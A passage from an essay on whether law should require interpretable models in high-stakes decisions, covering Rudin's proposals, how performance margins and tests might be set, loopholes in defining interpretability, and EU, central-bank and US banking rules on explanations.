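| Predicting which claims are fraudulent | a points system using claim records | yes, if it does as well in a test |
| Choosing which documents to request | a checklist, for ordinary claims | perhaps |
| Reading letters and bank statements | none agreed | no |
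| Writing to the claimant | none agreed | no |

If a benefit is open to anyone with less than €10,000 in savings, checking that condition means comparing two numbers, and a language model has no advantage over an ordinary program in doing so. Some legal conditions, such as whether two people live together as a couple, are harder to apply, and the program would need a caseworker to judge those.

The company would prefer to describe the job as a single task, while a challenger would prefer to divide it. One reasonable compromise is to apply the law to each step that changes what the claimant receives. But dividing the work could lower its quality, because an agent that handles the whole file might notice that the landlord's letter contradicts the bank statement. A fair test would therefore also compare the divided system with the undivided agent on the same claims.

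### How small a gap counts as equal?

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) treats interpretability as reducing accuracy only when the Rashomon set, the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's, contains no interpretable model. A wider margin makes the set more likely to contain one, so whoever sets the margin largely decides how often Rudin's stronger proposal applies.

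In the prisoner data, SLIM had a slightly lower AUC than the best other method on all six kinds of arrest. If "the same level of performance" allowed no loss, the proposal would apply to none of them. With a margin of 0.01 it would apply to three, and with a margin of 0.02 to all except murder and manslaughter.

The choice of measure can matter even more. For violent crime, predicting that nobody will reoffend can be as accurate as COMPAS. If accuracy were the law's only measure, this useless rule would count as an equally good interpretable model, and COMPAS would be illegal.

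Someone other than the company or its challenger should therefore choose the measure, and should do so before seeing any results. Medical researchers already work this way. The Swedish team, for example, set its margin in advance. Statisticians can work out how many cases a test needs to detect a given gap, but how many missed cancers to accept in exchange for a readable model is a value judgement, which a public authority is better placed to make than a company.

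The law would also need to require a large enough test. When a model that is right two thirds of the time is tested on 1,000 defendants, its measured accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the law treated any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie, a company selling a readable but less accurate model could get a tie by testing it on few people.

Fazelpour adds that a model's accuracy differs from the quality of the decisions people make with it, and that giving up some accuracy can sometimes improve those decisions. Rudin's work on the New York power grid supports this, because engineers who could read the model found errors in the data. In the apartment price experiments, however, people who could see the model's formula caught fewer of its mistakes. A law could require companies to compare the decisions people make with each model, which would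 be more informative but much more expensive than running two models on old records.

### Models that are readable only in name

Under the stronger proposal, companies would want their products to count as interpretable. One decision tree that controls a simulated running robot has 4,878 tests but still counts as a decision tree. A concept bottleneck can display a list of concepts that doesn't restrict its answers, as Tapli and colleagues showed with terms from Roman law. A points system could have five readable inputs, one of which is a "risk index" computed by a neural network.

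The weaker proposal creates the opposite incentive. A company that wants to sell a black box benefits if interpretable methods look bad, so it would rather test few of them.

Rudin's account of interpretability leaves these loopholes open. She describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose output must rise when a certain input rises. A complicated neural network can meet that constraint. If the law accepted the whole spectrum, the stronger proposal would hardly restrict anyone.

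A law could instead require a test of what people can do with the model. An examiner could give the model and a few case files to someone who didn't build it, such as a defence lawyer, and ask them to work out the model's output in each case. Most lawyers could do this with the CORELS list in a minute. A 4,878-test tree would probably fail because the lawyer couldn't say how it behaves in general, and the points system would fail at the risk index. The examiner would also have to change what the model displays and check that its answer changes as the display suggests, since a concept score can be easy to read and still misdescribe the computation.

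### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Police and criminal courts come under a separate EU directive.

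Rudin complained that the GDPR calls only for an explanation and doesn't make clear whether it must be accurate, complete or faithful. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly answered her in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found she couldn't afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It withheld anything further as a trade secret.

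The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The complexity of the calculation didn't excuse the company from explaining it, and a complicated formula or a list of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither would be concise or easy to understand. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Under a rule like this, COMPAS's owner could not rely on secrecy alone to withhold an explanation.

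"Actually applied" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, and a second model that merely gave similar scores would seem to fall short. But the CJEU also said that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can do that with any black box by rerunning it with a higher income or a lower debt, so the ruling requires an explanation but not an interpretable model.

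Günther and colleagues found this kind of explanation uninformative for models that can be any smooth function. Their finding matters less for the Austrian woman, because they measured how much an explanation reveals about a model's behaviour in other cases, and she wanted to contest one decision. If she learns that a different address would have changed the result, she has something to argue about, even if she knows nothing else about the model. Rudin makes a more practical objection, that the smallest change may differ from person to person. One applicant might find it easiest to pay off €1,000 of debt and another to earn more, and the company doesn't know which change is easier for whom.

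The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. It lists some by use in Annex III, including systems for law enforcement and for deciding who gets public benefits. Others count as high-risk because they are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. None of the main rules on transparency requires an interpretable model:

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
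|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | for some automated decisions, human intervention and a chance to contest them | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | an explanation for the affected person, as the CJEU described it in 2025 | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | enough transparency, and instructions, for the organisation using the system to interpret its output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | a design that lets people oversee the system and override it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
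| AI Act, Article 86 | an explanation for the affected person | August 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cobalt, the first date covers law enforcement and the second covers medical devices, so the rules would apply to the defendant's case eight months before they applied to the mammogram.

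According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, a company may keep supplying a type of system it put on the market before the deadline without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Even these systems must comply by August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. A benefits office that installs an agent in 2027 might therefore have almost three years before the agent must comply, although a developer that keeps replacing the underlying model may lose the exemption much sooner.

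Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a person made with a system's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally doesn't. But it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so a woman whose mammogram an AI misread would have no claim under it. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a lawyer could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

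How much Article 86 requires is also uncertain. A benefits office might explain that a caseworker refused a claim because the system gave it a high fraud score and a document was missing. This describes the system's role but not how it works. Günther and colleagues expect Article 86 to require more, and find it hard to imagine that current methods for explaining single predictions would be adequate. If courts agree, developers of complicated models might have to guarantee how their models behave in cases similar to the one being explained, and many would find it simpler to use an interpretable model.

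### What financial supervisors ask of banks

A 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, comes closer to Rudin's weaker proposal. *Managing explanations*, by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, suggests that financial supervisors could require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. A bank might do this by showing how much better the complex model performs than simpler "challenger" models in various scenarios. This is stricter than Rudin's version, which only requires a company to report the comparison.

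The paper, which gives its authors' own views, also suggests waivers for complex models that fall short of the usual standard of explainability but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards such as repeated stability tests, human oversight and an automatic way to stop the model. Supervisors might let banks use complex models for only certain kinds of risk when calculating how much capital they must hold.

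Some existing rules are tougher. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks that a model from an outside supplier isn't fit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. If applied strictly, this rule would exclude every commercial language model. An international body of insurance supervisors takes a middle position, advising insurers to consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools for explaining a complex model have limitations.

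Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not expect a solution for language models soon. They note that banks may never learn how the models they buy were trained, and think this may limit language models to low-risk work.

In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, and two other agencies replaced their guidance on the risks of using models, and the new guidance leaves out language models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that generative and agentic AI are too new and change too quickly to be covered, and that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of them. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable. It also replaces a handbook that had told examiners to consider whether a model was explainable enough for its use. An American bank that scores borrowers with boosted trees now has official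 advice on how to check them, but this advice doesn't cover a bank that uses a language model for the same job, even though language models are much harder to understand.

### What such laws might cost

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that prohibiting the best-performing models could keep banks from managing risks well and serving customers better. Rudin's stronger proposal avoids most of this loss because it allows any black box that performs better than the interpretable models. It could still do harm if a poor test wrongly showed that an interpretable model performed as well, or if patients had to wait years for a comparison. A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by letting hospitals use a promising black box during the comparison. Rudin also warns that if the law applied too broadly, companies might stay out of fields where machine learning could benefit society.

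Companies also have less reason to develop a model if they must publish it, since a business that charges for each prediction can't charge much for a rule that fits on a card. Rudin regards this as the one major obstacle that only policy can remove. She suggests paying the developer a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and thinks that academics and charitable foundations would be interested in such work. Her proposal is plausible for a points system, which a small research group can produce, but less so for a mammography network that needs an expensive collection of images. A ban on scoring defendants wouldn't stop developers of frontier models from building general-purpose systems, because they would lose only one use among thousands.

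Rudin also thinks the present incentives are bad. A prisoner may serve years too long because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed estimates from the company BreezoMeter that showed good air quality while people were finding ash on their cars. The government's free index would have been reliable. Rudin accepts that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to reveal its model, but in this case the public would have lost little.

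Another worry is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so people who raise their credit score should also have become better borrowers. That reply works for the CORELS list, since nobody can change their age or erase past offences. It works less well for benefit fraud. If a published rule flags claims with a round-number rent, a dishonest claimant can write €703 instead of €700. In such cases, a regulator could examine the rule in confidence, much as the CJEU proposed for trade secrets, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

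A law could also lock in one definition of interpretability. A 2018 law that defined an interpretable model as one with at most ten rules would have excluded the additive models that did well on credit data, along with every image classifier. A test of what a lawyer or radiologist can do with the model would stay useful longer than a limit on its form, and regulators could set a different test for each field. But a flexible standard gives developers less certainty about what will pass, and gives those with good lawyers more room to argue that a barely readable model qualifies. For risk scores, where people already agree on what a short rule looks like, a fixed limit might be worth its rigidity. For language models, any definition written now would probably be wrong, and a wrong definition would do less damage in a duty to publish comparisons than in a ban.
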